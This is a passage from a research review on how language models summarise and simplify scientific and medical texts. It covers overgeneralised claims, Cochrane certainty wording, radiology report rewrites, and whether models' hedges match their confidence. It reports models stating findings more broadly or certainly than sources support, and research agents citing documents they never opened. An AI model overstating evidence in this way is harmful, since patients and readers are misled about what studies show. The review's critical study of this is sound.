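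The summaries by GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not differ from the abstracts by a statistically significant amount. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet this is weak reassurance, because it generalised twice as many texts as the original researchers did (40 against 20) and the difference narrowly missed significance.

Peters and Chin-Yee judged the summaries against the abstracts and did not assess whether the wider claims were true or well supported, so these percentages are not error rates. Utrecht University's news item about the study, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, nevertheless reports that the models "produce inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases.

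### What an odds ratio of 4.85 means

Peters and Chin-Yee compared models with people using the 100 clinical articles. Medical experts had summarised each article for physicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*, and GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek wrote 600 summaries of the same articles. The odds of containing a generalised claim were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

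The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

odds ratio = odds for the models / odds for the humans

An odds ratio is close to the ratio of frequencies only when the event is rare. If 40% of the human summaries contained a generalised claim, for example, their odds would be 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.85 would give the models odds of 3.23, or a frequency of 76%. The models would then generalise about 1.9 times as often as the humans, even though the odds ratio is nearly 5.

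The gap was much larger for Llama 3.3, which generalised in 89 of 100 summaries, compared with 20 of 100 abstracts, or 4.45 times as often. The odds of generalising were 89/11 for the summaries and 20/80 for the abstracts, an odds ratio of about 32. The paper's odds ratio, adjusted for other factors, is 39, and it describes the summaries as 39 times more likely to generalise. The summaries cannot have generalised 39 times as often, because 39 times the abstracts' rate of 20% is 780%.

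The 4.85 figure also averages over models with very different results. The paper's regression coefficients convert to odds ratios of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo when accessed directly by software, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* widened the claim further. It reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were "five times more likely" than human experts to oversimplify findings in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. This treats the odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies, and the comparison with humans covered only 600 of the models' summaries, none of them by Llama.

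In this comparison, experts wrote the human summaries for other experts, and those summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalised. Press officers have more reason to exaggerate and might have done worse, so the odds ratio doesn't show how the models compare with people who write about research for the public.

### Asking for accuracy made most models worse

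Telling the models "do not introduce any inaccuracies when summarizing" roughly doubled the odds of a generalised claim compared with the plain request (odds ratio 1.90, interval 1.11 to 3.26). DeepSeek had the largest rise, from 46 summaries with such claims to 87. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose count fell from 31 to 24, reducing its excess over the abstracts from 11% to 4%. Telling the models to "take a deep breath" and work step by step made no significant difference overall, though some models generalised more and others less.

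Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then think of one, but they say that nobody has tested this in models. The request may also have failed to help because it does not mention scope, and "coffee does not increase early heartbeats" contains no obvious inaccuracy for a model to avoid. That would not explain why the request raised the rate of generalised summaries, but length might. A single generalised claim is enough to mark a whole summary as generalised, so if the request led to longer summaries, it could raise the rate without making any one claim more likely to be broad. The published analysis adjusts for temperature and repeated testing, but not for length.

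### Two opposite results about temperature

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Belem and colleagues found that a temperature of 0, also called greedy decoding, raised certainty distortion. Peters and Chin-Yee measured generalised claims instead and found the reverse, with a temperature of 0 cutting the odds of such a claim by 76% compared with 0.7. They recommend the low setting for summaries where a mistake would matter.

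| | Peters and Chin-Yee | Belem and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | summarise an abstract | paraphrase one scientific sentence or rewrite it as news |
| What counts | a generic, a present-tense result or a recommendation | any change in how certain the sentence sounds |
| Setting compared with 0 | 0.7 | 1, with the least probable words excluded |
| Models | released by early 2025 | five models run in 2026 |
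| Effect of 0 | 76% lower odds of a generalised claim | 9% to 20% more distortion, mostly upward |

Any of these differences could account for the disagreement, but both results can also be right. Suppose a paper reports that drug T "may reduce headache frequency in this population", and a model rewrites this as "drug T reduced headaches in the trial". The rewrite sounds more certain because it drops "may", but it is narrower in scope because it describes only the trial. The first study's coders would mark it as restricted, and the second study's judge would probably record certainty inflation. A low temperature could therefore keep a summary closer to the people studied while making its claims about them sound more certain. Most people who use a chatbot through its website can't change the temperature.

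### What later models do

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models generalised more than older ones, but their 2025 results are now dated. The newest models they tested are from early 2025, and the period they covered ended in March of that year. Even in that period, ChatGPT-4.5 was an exception, producing fewer generalised summaries than GPT-4 Turbo.

The study also has two limits that newer models would not remove. First, none of the requests asked for a summary for lay readers, so the rates apply to ordinary summaries, and asking for simple language might raise or lower them. Second, an abstract is an imperfect standard for judging a summary. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities,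 the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion, so a summary could match its abstract exactly and still claim more than the researchers did in the body of the paper.

The best evidence on later models comes from a harder task, in which a system searches for documents and writes a long report with citations. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested seven such systems for "smoothed" claims. These are conclusions that the cited documents partly support but that are stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. For each main conclusion, one AI agent searched the full text of the cited documents for support, and another searched for limits and counter-evidence. A model then rated the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means that the smoothing is serious enough to mislead. The table shows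 the results on the largest of the four question sets.

| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

Overclaiming evidently continued after the models of early 2025. One recurring pattern closely resembles turning a quantified claim into a generic one. For example, a report stated that models built on self-attention, a common design for neural networks, need far fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. But the cited papers showed advantages only for some image models in particular comparisons, and their results suggested the opposite when training data were scarce.

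The rates are probably too high, though. A human annotator scored a sample of 73 claims and gave 3 or above to only 62% of those the judge had scored that high. The rates also can't be compared with the 2025 rates to show a trend, because these reports combine many sources and claims are judged against the full text of all of them. The order of the companies has changed, however. Peters and Chin-Yee advised people to use Claude for summarising science, but on this newer test both Claude systems smoothed about twice as many claims as the two GPT systems.

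Some of the overclaiming happens because the models don't read the documents they cite. Luna opened only 19% of them and Sonnet 5 only 2%. For the rest, they relied on search results, which seldom include a study's limitations. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their claims to the evidence. The share of claims scoring 3 or more fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the documents or only the instructions reduced it much less. So an instruction can reduce overclaiming when it names the problem and the model has the full documents, unlike the general request for accuracy that backfired in 2025.

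### The same sentence can be narrow to its author and broad to its reader

Whether a generic misleads also depends on how people read it. Peters and colleagues showed 18 research conclusions from psychology and biomedicine to 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, mostly psychologists and biomedical researchers. They also ran 50 trials with each of two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Each conclusion had a generic version ("statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events"), a past-tense version and a version hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". Each participant saw every conclusion once, six in each wording, and rated on five-point scales how widely it applied, from "only to the people studied" to "all people", and how credible it was.

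The table shows how far the ratings of generics differed from those of laypeople, in points on the scale.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

A psychologist who writes "people overestimate how much gossiping encourages listeners' self-disclosure" may therefore have a narrower group in mind than a lay reader will. The gap is modest, at a third to half a point, but between biomedical researchers and DeepSeek it is a full point. In their ratings, both models consistently link generic wording with broad and well-supported findings, although Peters and colleagues stress that these ratings are not beliefs. This link could be one reason models use generics so often in summaries.

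Peters and colleagues found that changing a conclusion from a generic to the past tense lowered psychologists' and biomedical researchers' ratings of its scope more than laypeople's. This counts against the idea that experts rate generics lower because they know how research in their field works and silently add the missing limits. If they did, the wording should matter less to them than to laypeople.

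As a result, psychologists rated past-tense conclusions about 0.8 points narrower than laypeople did, a larger gap than for generics. This weakens the case for one remedy Peters and Chin-Yee proposed, that developers make models summarise results in the past tense. It also affects how to read their headline rates. They coded a change from "reduced" to "reduces" as an overgeneralisation, but many lay readers would have understood "reduced" broadly anyway. For these readers, omitting the dose or the 26 weeks may matter more than changing the tense.

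Across all groups, people found past-tense conclusions slightly more credible than generics (by 0.05 points) and hedged ones slightly less credible (by 0.14). Yet when asked which wording would best report a single significant result of medium size, 55% of laypeople and 48% of the experts chose "this study suggests", while only 6% and 3% chose the generic. Many participants dismissed "might" as too vague to be informative. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic in 52% of its trials, and in one trial it explained that this wording is "easiest for non-expert audiences to interpret and use". DeepSeek chose the generic in only 4%.

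The study has some weaknesses as evidence about ordinary readers. Almost all of the laypeople (179 of 192) had a bachelor's degree, and they read single sentences without the article around them. The experts worked in the relevant fields but hadn't written the conclusions they rated. The scale also fits some items badly, since "all people" is an odd answer for a vaccine given to newborn babies. A high rating could mean that the sentence sounds broad or that the reader believes the finding applies broadly.

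### When a broader claim is the better one

Science depends on generalising. Researchers run trials to learn about people beyond the participants, and a patient who asks about a tablet wants to know what it will do for them now. Grawitch objects in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that what counts as a mistake therefore depends on what a summary is for. A general statement may be more useful than a list of conditions to a reader who wants to know what a study means in practice.

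Peters and Chin-Yee accept much of this. They write that generalisations are essential to science when the evidence supports them, and that generics can make complex findings easier to understand. But they argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the claims in that text. The original researchers may have kept a conclusion narrow because the evidence didn't support a wider one, and the reader of the summary can't tell. Peters told Live Science that generalising can "seem benign, or even helpful" until one notices that the meaning has changed.

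The reply is convincing when someone asks for a summary of one paper. It is weaker when someone asks whether statins prevent heart attacks, because that answer should be judged against all the evidence, which may well support a general claim. DeepSeek often defended its high ratings by pointing to related findings or scientific consensus. Peters and colleagues grant that such ratings can sometimes be right, but add that even a well-replicated general claim leaves out differences between people, and that the published literature a model learns from contains too few studies that found no effect.

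A summary can also generalise while still letting the reader see the limits of the claim. In *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, Spitale and Germani (2026) argue that how much information a summary removes matters less than whether the reader can recover it. "Drug T reduces headaches" gives the reader no way to recover the details of the study. "Drug T reduces headaches, judging by one 12-week study of 120 adults" makes the same general claim, but a reader who is 70, or who expects to take the tablet for years, can see that the study might not apply to them.

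## Do plain-language health texts written by AI keep the limits of the evidence?

AI-written health summaries can describe the limits of the evidence better than summaries by human experts, at least when the model gets detailed instructions. But in the main trial of this question, the AI summaries still described those limits inadequately in more than a third of assessments. When asked only for easier wording, models have often left out important details. Less is known about radiology reports rewritten for patients, because many evaluations score the readability or accuracy of the whole text without checking whether a possible diagnosis is still presented as only possible.

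### How Cochrane puts certainty into words

Much of this research uses reviews by Cochrane, an international network that gathers the trials of a treatment and judges them together. Each Cochrane review includes a plain-language summary for the public. The reviewers rate the certainty of the evidence for each main result with a four-level system called GRADE. Results from randomised trials start at "high". Reviewers lower the rating if the trials had serious flaws, contradicted each other, included too few people or studied patients unlike those the review is about. They also lower it if unfavourable results seem to have gone unpublished.

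Cochrane recommends set wording for each level. Suppose its reviewers combined several trials of drug T, the invented migraine tablet. The table shows how their conclusion would change with the rating, even if the estimated benefit stayed the same.

| Certainty of evidence | How the true effect compares with the estimate | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Reviewers are very confident that it is close | "Drug T reduces headache days." |
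| Moderate | It is probably close, but could be substantially different | "Drug T probably reduces headache days." |
| Low | It may be substantially different | "Drug T may reduce headache days." |
| Very low | It is likely to be substantially different | "It is unclear if drug T reduces headache days." |

The size of an effect is worded separately from the certainty of the evidence. *Classification of Cochrane Plain Language Summaries by Conclusiveness Using Transformer-Based Models* (Mijatović, Ursić and colleagues, 2026) gives "causes a large reduction" as the suggested phrase for a large effect with high certainty. With moderate certainty, the phrase would become "probably causes a large reduction".

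High-certainty evidence gets no hedge, so a moderate-certainty result reads like a high-certainty one if a model deletes "probably", and so does a low-certainty result if it deletes "may". A model can also hedge too much, because if every sentence has a "may", readers can no longer tell the strong results from the weak ones.

The scheme works only if readers understand the words as Cochrane intends them. Mijatović and colleagues had experts sort Cochrane summaries by how conclusive they were, and the experts struggled to interpret "may help" and "probably works" consistently. A patient is even less likely to know that "may" stands for a particular rating.

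### What human authors achieve

Human-written Cochrane summaries often leave readers without a usable conclusion. In *Conclusiveness, linguistic characteristics and readability of Cochrane plain language summaries*, Banić, Fidahić and colleagues (2022) sorted 4,360 summaries published up to February 2019 into nine categories and reported that 80% had no conclusive message. That figure includes both summaries that were honest about uncertain evidence and summaries that were poorly written.

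In 1,184 of the summaries (27%), the authors said which way the evidence pointed but called it weak or asked for more research. In another 2,313 (53%), they gave no opinion or an unclear one, so readers couldn't tell what the review had concluded about the treatment. They stated a firm conclusion in only 425 (10%), and the remaining 438 summaries covered reviews that had found no eligible trials. Banić and colleagues stress that an inconclusive summary is not a bad one if it reflects the review accurately. They criticize only the summaries that lack a clear closing message.

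More recent summaries seem to do better. Mijatović and colleagues regrouped the nine categories into three and applied them to 213 summaries published between September 2024 and May 2025. Of these, 28% had an unclear conclusion or none, compared with 63% in the older collection, and 21% had a firm conclusion, up from 10%. Differences in labelling may explain part of the change, since mostly different people labelled the two collections and the two experts who labelled the newer one agreed only moderately (kappa 0.57).

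When human authors simplify, they rarely change the overall conclusion. *Linguistic analysis of plain language summaries and corresponding scientific summaries* (Šuto, Marušić and Buljan, 2023) compared the lay summary and the scientific abstract of 275 Cochrane reviews on cancer treatments. The lay summaries were about 40% shorter (a median of 364 words against 604), and readers needed 13 years of education to understand them instead of nearly 17. Only seven of the 275 pairs (2.5%) fell into different categories of conclusiveness.

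This shows that authors can shorten and simplify a medical text without changing its main message. But the nine categories can't show whether they kept the exact certainty, because moderate and high certainty count as the same category. A lay summary that turned "probably reduces" into "reduces" would still match its abstract.

### A trial of ChatGPT-4o against human authors

In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) used the 18 most recent Cochrane reviews of treatments as of 2 December 2024, leaving out two that they had used to develop their prompt. They gave ChatGPT-4o one abstract at a time, kept its first answer, errors included, and compared it with the summary that the review's own authors had published. All 36 texts had the same formatting, and the assessors didn't know who had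 written which.

Two members of a Cochrane editorial group and 11 laypeople rated the summaries, with each summary receiving two ratings from the Cochrane members and two from the laypeople. The non-inferiority trial tested whether ChatGPT's summaries scored more than one point below the human-written ones on a ten-point scale. ChatGPT's scored slightly higher, with median ratings of 9 against 8 for how well the text informed the reader, 9 against 8 for level of detail, and 10 against 8 for ease of reading. Assessors considered the AI summary good enough to submit in 64% of cases and the human one in 36%. They correctly identified AI-written text only 20% of the time.

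The evidence about uncertainty comes from a separate ten-item checklist, which only the two Cochrane members completed. Each percentage in the table is a share of 36 assessments, two for each of the 18 summaries.

| Checklist item | ChatGPT-4o | Human authors |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the template's headings | 100% | 83% |
| Has a descriptive title | 100% | 67% |
| Gives satisfactory key messages | 89% | 69% |
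| Introduces the topic and aims | 100% | 94% |
| Briefly explains the methods | 97% | 92% |
| Summarises the results sufficiently | 94% | 61% |
| Describes the limits of the evidence sufficiently | 64% | 36% |
| Reports how current the evidence is | 97% | 100% |
| Uses everyday language without jargon | 75% | 61% |
| Follows the style rules | 97% | 89% |

ChatGPT's summaries described the limits of the evidence sufficiently in 23 of 36 assessments, and the human summaries did so in 13. This was still ChatGPT's weakest item, well below its other items, and it was the human authors' weakest too. ChatGPT's summaries said too little about the limits in 13 assessments, even though Cochrane abstracts normally state how certain the evidence is.

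The difference between ChatGPT and the human authors is statistically significant (p = 0.018), but that calculation treats all 36 assessments as independent, when they came from two people judging the same 18 summaries. The evidence is therefore weaker than the p-value implies. The item also allows only a yes or no answer, so a summary that mentioned the trials were small could pass even if it used "reduces" for a drug's effect on headaches where the review used "may reduce".

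### A model with the marking scheme

Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based their prompt on Cochrane's guidance for writing plain-language summaries and revised it several times. With some early prompts, ChatGPT invented content, omitted content or changed its meaning. The researchers used these failures to refine the instructions and also asked ChatGPT for suggestions. They tested summaries of the two pilot reviews on two of the assessors and adjusted the formatting in response. They chose the version that consistently gave accurate and complete results.

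The checklist came from the same Cochrane guidance as the prompt, so ChatGPT had in effect been told how its summaries would be assessed. The human authors may not have followed that guidance, and the researchers acknowledge that this could favour ChatGPT. The two Cochrane assessors didn't know which summaries were ChatGPT's, but they were co-authors of the study and may have shared their colleagues' idea of a good summary.

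The trial is therefore good evidence of what one model can do with a carefully developed prompt, but it doesn't show what happens when a patient pastes an abstract into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version. The failures of the early prompts suggest that the results would be worse, although the paper doesn't report how many failures there were.

The trial also provides little evidence about very simple explanations. Both sets of summaries had a median Flesch reading-ease score of 43 out of 100, which is typical of texts for university students. ChatGPT could well be worse at keeping the limits of the evidence in a text for twelve-year-olds.

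A model may be able to recognise the limits of the evidence even if it leaves them out. Mijatović and colleagues asked GPT-4o to sort the 213 recent Cochrane summaries by conclusiveness, giving it the same definitions as the experts but no examples. It matched the experts' final labels in 74% of cases, and agreed with those labels as closely as the two experts agreed with each other.

### When the request is only to simplify

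Researchers gave GPT-4, a model from 2023, a much more basic request to simplify advice about preventing heart disease. Given one example or none, it often left out critical details. The researchers then added brief reminders of the important topics, a technique they called rubric prompting. The resulting advice was more complete than the answers to the basic request. It was also easier to read and had simpler sentences.

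For drug T, a rubric might say, "Put this in plain language. Mention who took part, how long the trial lasted, how sure the researchers are and what they did not test." Without the last two items, the model might describe the drug and its benefits fully but leave out all the uncertainty. A rubric helps preserve only the information it lists. The researchers who tested GPT-4 looked for missing medical content in general, so their result doesn't show how often the model dropped uncertainty.

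A reminder may also lead a model to make something up. Ovelman, Kugley and colleagues (2024), in *The use of a large language model to create plain language summaries*, had Claude 2 summarise ten evidence reviews for a US government health agency. Its first versions were very short, so the researchers used a second prompt to ask for more information, including the number of patients if the summary had left it out. Three of the final summaries gave a wrong total for patients where the source had stated none. The researchers suggest telling the model not to predict a number that the text doesn't report. A reminder about certainty could carry the same risk, since a model might supply a confidence level for a source that gives none.

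Ovelman and colleagues assessed ten plain-language summaries written by Claude 2. Only one included every key point, and two left out more than three. One summary of a review on vaccine safety grouped the findings under "vaccines routinely given to children" instead of naming the vaccines, which removed a limit on the scope of the findings. The researchers did not score certainty of evidence separately. Claude 2 dates from 2023, so these counts are a poor guide to current models.

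### Readers liked the AI summaries but learned less from them

The laypeople in the ChatGPT-4o trial rated how well the summaries informed them but took no comprehension test, and ratings and comprehension can differ. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?*, measured both with 150 American crowdworkers who had no medical training and had taken no advanced biology courses. They started with 50 scientific abstracts that had human-written lay summaries and had a language model write six more summaries of each. One prompt set no particular goal, and the others aimed for simplicity, informativeness, coherence, faithfulness or all four.

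Participants rated the AI and human summaries about equally on nearly every measure, though the version written for simplicity received the lowest ratings for simplicity. But they answered the same multiple-choice questions more accurately after reading the human summaries, even though standard readability formulas had scored every type of AI summary as easier to read.

One possible explanation is that the human writers provided more useful background. Participants who rated a summary's background higher also tended to answer more questions correctly, although the same was true of the other ratings. The data also have a weakness, because only 459 of the 1,346 complete responses used in the comparison passed the researchers' stricter checks for attention and reasonable completion times.

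Guo and colleagues' results show that a reader's approval is weak evidence of understanding. This probably applies to caveats too, but the study did not test whether readers understood how certain the findings they read about were. To test that, researchers would have to ask something like "Does this tablet still work after 12 weeks?" and offer "Nobody knows yet" as an answer.

Krenn (2026), in *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, reviewed 31 studies in which language models simplified such materials. Only experts judged whether the simplified texts were understandable, and no study tested them on laypeople. The texts often scored high for similarity to the originals even when they were less accurate.

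### Radiology reports scored for general accuracy

Patients in many countries can now open their radiology reports online, sometimes before a doctor has discussed them. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* (Alabed, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) combined 38 studies in which models produced 12,922 simplified reports. Patients and other laypeople rated the simplified versions 4.04 out of 5 for understandability, compared with 2.16 for the originals. Clinicians rated the simplified versions 4.45 for accuracy and 4.53 for completeness. About 7.2% of the simplified reports contained an error, and 0.9% contained a clinically significant one, though the second figure comes from only two studies.

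The review does not report results for diagnostic uncertainty separately. Its low error rates are hard to reconcile with Du and colleagues' finding that patient versions of hospital documents often did not keep the original level of certainty. Clinicians checking a report for errors in general may overlook a missing "possible", or Du and colleagues may have scored the documents too strictly. Researchers could settle this by having clinicians compare the certainty of each finding before and after the rewrite, much as Belem and colleagues did for single sentences with an AI judge.

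Doshi, Amin and colleagues (2025) aimed mainly for easy reading when they developed the Rads-Lit tool, described in *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*. They tried 79 prompts and kept the five that produced the lowest reading levels. Two reviewers compared a few outputs from each for accuracy and faithfulness to the original only after that selection. The final prompt told the model to "interpret this radiology finding at the 5th grade level". It lowered the average reading level from grade 13.7 to 6.2, and half of its outputs had 55 words or fewer.

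Radiologists agreed in 85% of ratings that the simplified text was free of inaccurate or misleading details, and in 83% that it included everything important. In 77%, they were comfortable sending it to patients without supervision. Doshi and colleagues didn't ask whether the text kept the reporting radiologist's uncertainty. A 55-word output leaves little room for it, and a model told to "interpret" a finding may go beyond rewording it.

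A general rating for completeness may not reveal that a text has lost qualifications. In *Improving patient understanding of oncology imaging*, radiologists compared short AI summaries of cancer scans with full-length simplified versions. For the 30 lung cancer reports, they rated the summaries higher for completeness and factual correctness. They may have been judging whether the text covered the main points, which a summary can do well even if it omits every qualification.

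### Radiology studies that looked at uncertainty

Bozer and Pekçevik (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Large Language Models in Explaining Radiology Reports*, scored uncertainty separately. In May 2025 they submitted 100 CT and MRI reports to the free versions of three chatbots, asking only "Can you explain my radiology report?" Two radiologists agreed on scores for each answer. For uncertainty language, an answer scored 2 if it fully acknowledged doubt or limitations, 1 if it partly did, and 0 if it didn't.

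| Average score | ChatGPT | Gemini | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness (0 to 2) | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.97 |
| Uncertainty language (0 to 2) | 0.88 | 1.18 | 1.62 |
| Reading ease (higher is easier) | 60.3 | 49.1 | 45.6 |

All three chatbots scored the same for correctness, but Copilot's score for uncertainty language was nearly twice ChatGPT's, a difference that measuring correctness alone would have missed. ChatGPT's answers were the easiest to read and contained the least uncertainty language, while Copilot's were the hardest to read and contained the most. This fits the idea that simplifying the wording removes expressions of uncertainty, but three chatbots are too few to establish it, and they differ in many other ways.

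However, more uncertainty language isn't necessarily better. Bozer and Pekçevik scored whether an answer expressed doubt, not whether it matched the doubt in the original report. They also chose reports with clear diagnostic findings, so some of Copilot's caution may have been unnecessary. Their examples of uncertainty language include "clinical correlation is advised", which is close to a phrase that many radiologists and clinicians dismiss as empty. A chatbot could get full marks by adding such a sentence to every answer, even if it described a possible tumour as definite.

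*Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* (Erdem, Kirilmaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 reports with GPT-5's rewrites for readers with a high school education. Three orthopaedic surgeons rated the rewrites for accuracy, completeness, understandability and the risk of misleading patients, and the median score was 5 out of 5 on every measure. When any surgeon gave a text 3 or less, the researchers re-examined it for specific kinds of error, including loss of uncertainty. They describe some texts that omitted findings and others that made findings sound less extensive or less severe than in the original, but they don't describe any loss of uncertainty.

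This is mildly reassuring about a fairly recent model, but the method could easily have missed dropped hedges. The researchers looked for specific errors only in the 20 reports that received a low rating. If GPT-5 had changed "possible tear" to "tear" and all three surgeons had still given the text a 4, the researchers would not have checked it for errors. The surgeons also disagreed about which texts deserved low marks. One of them gave 32 of the 39 low ratings, and no two surgeons gave the same text a low rating on the same measure. The prompt also asked for treatment advice, so a surgeon's overall score covered much more than faithfulness to the report.

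A rewrite can add certainty even when experts check it. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, Horr, Walther and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simplify an invented brain scan report. Two radiologists, each with more than ten years of experience, reviewed the text to make sure it preserved the diagnostic content and clinical meaning. Fifty adults then received the simplified version, and another 50 received the original. The simplified version scored 4.21 out of 5 for overall impression, compared with 2.05 for the original.

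The approved text still contained several conclusions that the original had not established. It gave a meningioma, a usually benign tumour visible on the scan, as the cause of the patient's headache. It described thickened sinus tissue as mild chronic inflammation, although the original had reported only nonspecific thickening. It also called the blood supply to the brain normal, when the original had said only that the images of the blood vessels were unremarkable. The model could make all these changes without deleting a hedge, by supplying causes and diagnoses that the radiologist had left open. Each one makes the report easier to follow.

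The readers could not notice the changes because each saw only one version. One questionnaire item lowered a report's score if the reader felt uncertain after reading it, so a text could score better if it presented an open question from the scan as settled. Horr and colleagues recommend that reviewers check explicitly for lost uncertainty and unsupported claims about causes before a patient sees the text.

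## Does a model sound surer when it answers a beginner or a child?

No published study appears to measure how certain a model sounds when it answers the same question for different audiences. Some studies compare a model's wording with its confidence when the prompt names no audience, and find that models rarely hedge unless asked to. Others vary the audience but measure length, vocabulary, accuracy or safety. A model will therefore probably sound sure when it answers a beginner, but it may sound just as sure when it answers an expert.

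The rewrites and summaries in the previous sections could be compared with a source text. An answer to a question has no source text, so any uncertainty in it has to come from the model. Suppose a child asks how soon drug T, the invented migraine tablet, starts to work. If the model would give a different answer each time it was asked, it shouldn't state one of them as a fact.

### How sure models sound when nobody names an audience

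Liu and colleagues score faithful calibration with the formula given earlier, which compares how decisive each claim sounds with how consistently the model repeats it in 20 more answers. A second model, the judge, splits the answer into claims, rates their decisiveness and checks each claim against the new answers. If it is unclear whether a new answer supports a claim, that counts as half a mismatch. The researchers then sort the answers into ten bands by confidence, average the faithfulness scores within each band, and take the mean of those ten averages.

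The last step, counting each confidence band equally, stops a model from scoring well just because it is usually confident. Suppose a model is 95% confident in 90 of its answers and 15% confident in the other ten, and states all 100 without a hedge. A plain average gives it 0.87. Counting the two bands equally gives it 0.55, because the ten answers it was unsure of but stated just as firmly now make up half the score.

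Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions about general knowledge, science, mathematics and other subjects. The table shows six of them. The middle column gives the average score when the prompt contained only the task. The last column gives the average with whichever of five prompts worked best on each set. Four of the five prompts asked the model to express uncertainty.

| Model | Task only | Best of five prompts |
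|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| OLMo 2 (7B) | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Tulu 3 (70B) | 0.37 | 0.50 |

Without special instructions, all 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. They often used no hedges, and their average decisiveness stayed close to 1 even when they were very uncertain. The scores leave out the responses, at most 5% of the total, in which a model declined to answer.

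Liu and colleagues describe scores of about 0.5 or less as worse than a random level of decisiveness, and the formula supports this. If every level of confidence counts equally, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, one that picks its level of certainty at random scores about 0.67, and one that always sounds 50% certain scores 0.75. None of these strategies takes the model's confidence into account, so the higher scores in the last column don't show that the models added hedges to the claims they were less confident about. In most of the models, Liu and colleagues found only a weak link between decisiveness and confidence, even when they prompted the models to express uncertainty.

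These models date from early 2025 or before, but the GPT-5 generation had a similar problem. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) compared how confident models' wording sounded with how accurate their answers were, which is calibration in the ordinary sense. They collected human ratings of how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded and trained a small program to predict those ratings. They then used the program to score models' answers to factual questions, both with an ordinary prompt and with one that told the model to hedge when unsure.

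The table shows two figures for each prompt. The first, the gap, is the average difference, in percentage points, between how confident the answers sounded and how often they were right. The second is the chance that a right answer sounded surer than a wrong one. At 50%, readers can't use the wording to tell right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and question set | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, told to hedge | Right sounds surer, ordinary prompt | Right sounds surer, told to hedge |
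|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, SimpleQA | 48 | 34 | 76% | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini, NQ-Open | 25 | 21 | 54% | 60% |
| GPT-5 mini, PopQA | 29 | 23 | 57% | 67% |
| Qwen3 (235B), SimpleQA | 30 | 19 | 51% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b, SimpleQA | 66 | 63 | 47% | 56% |

With an ordinary prompt, the wording was close to useless as a guide in four of the five rows. The exception was GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a hard question set on which the model got only about 20% right. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so the 76% may partly reflect the model's willingness to say that it didn't know, which is also useful to a reader but different from hedging an answer.

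### What the hedges mean when a model does use them

A model might use hedges in its own way and still be consistent. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 90% confident, and only then, an attentive user could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* tested for this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. The researchers prompted the models to hedge when uncertain and again measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly. For each hedge, they averaged a model's confidence across all the sentences in which it used that hedge.

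The averages for different hedges were close together, so a model's choice between "possibly" and "probably" revealed little about its confidence. The averages also shifted with the subject. When the researchers used GPT-5's averages from one set of questions to predict its confidence on new questions from the same set, the typical error was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.26 on questions from a different set.

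Most models kept their hedges in a fairly stable order from one set to another, but much of that stability came from sentences with no hedge, which the researchers included in the ranking. When they removed those sentences, the average rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 (32B), but hardly changed for the small Qwen3 (1.7B).

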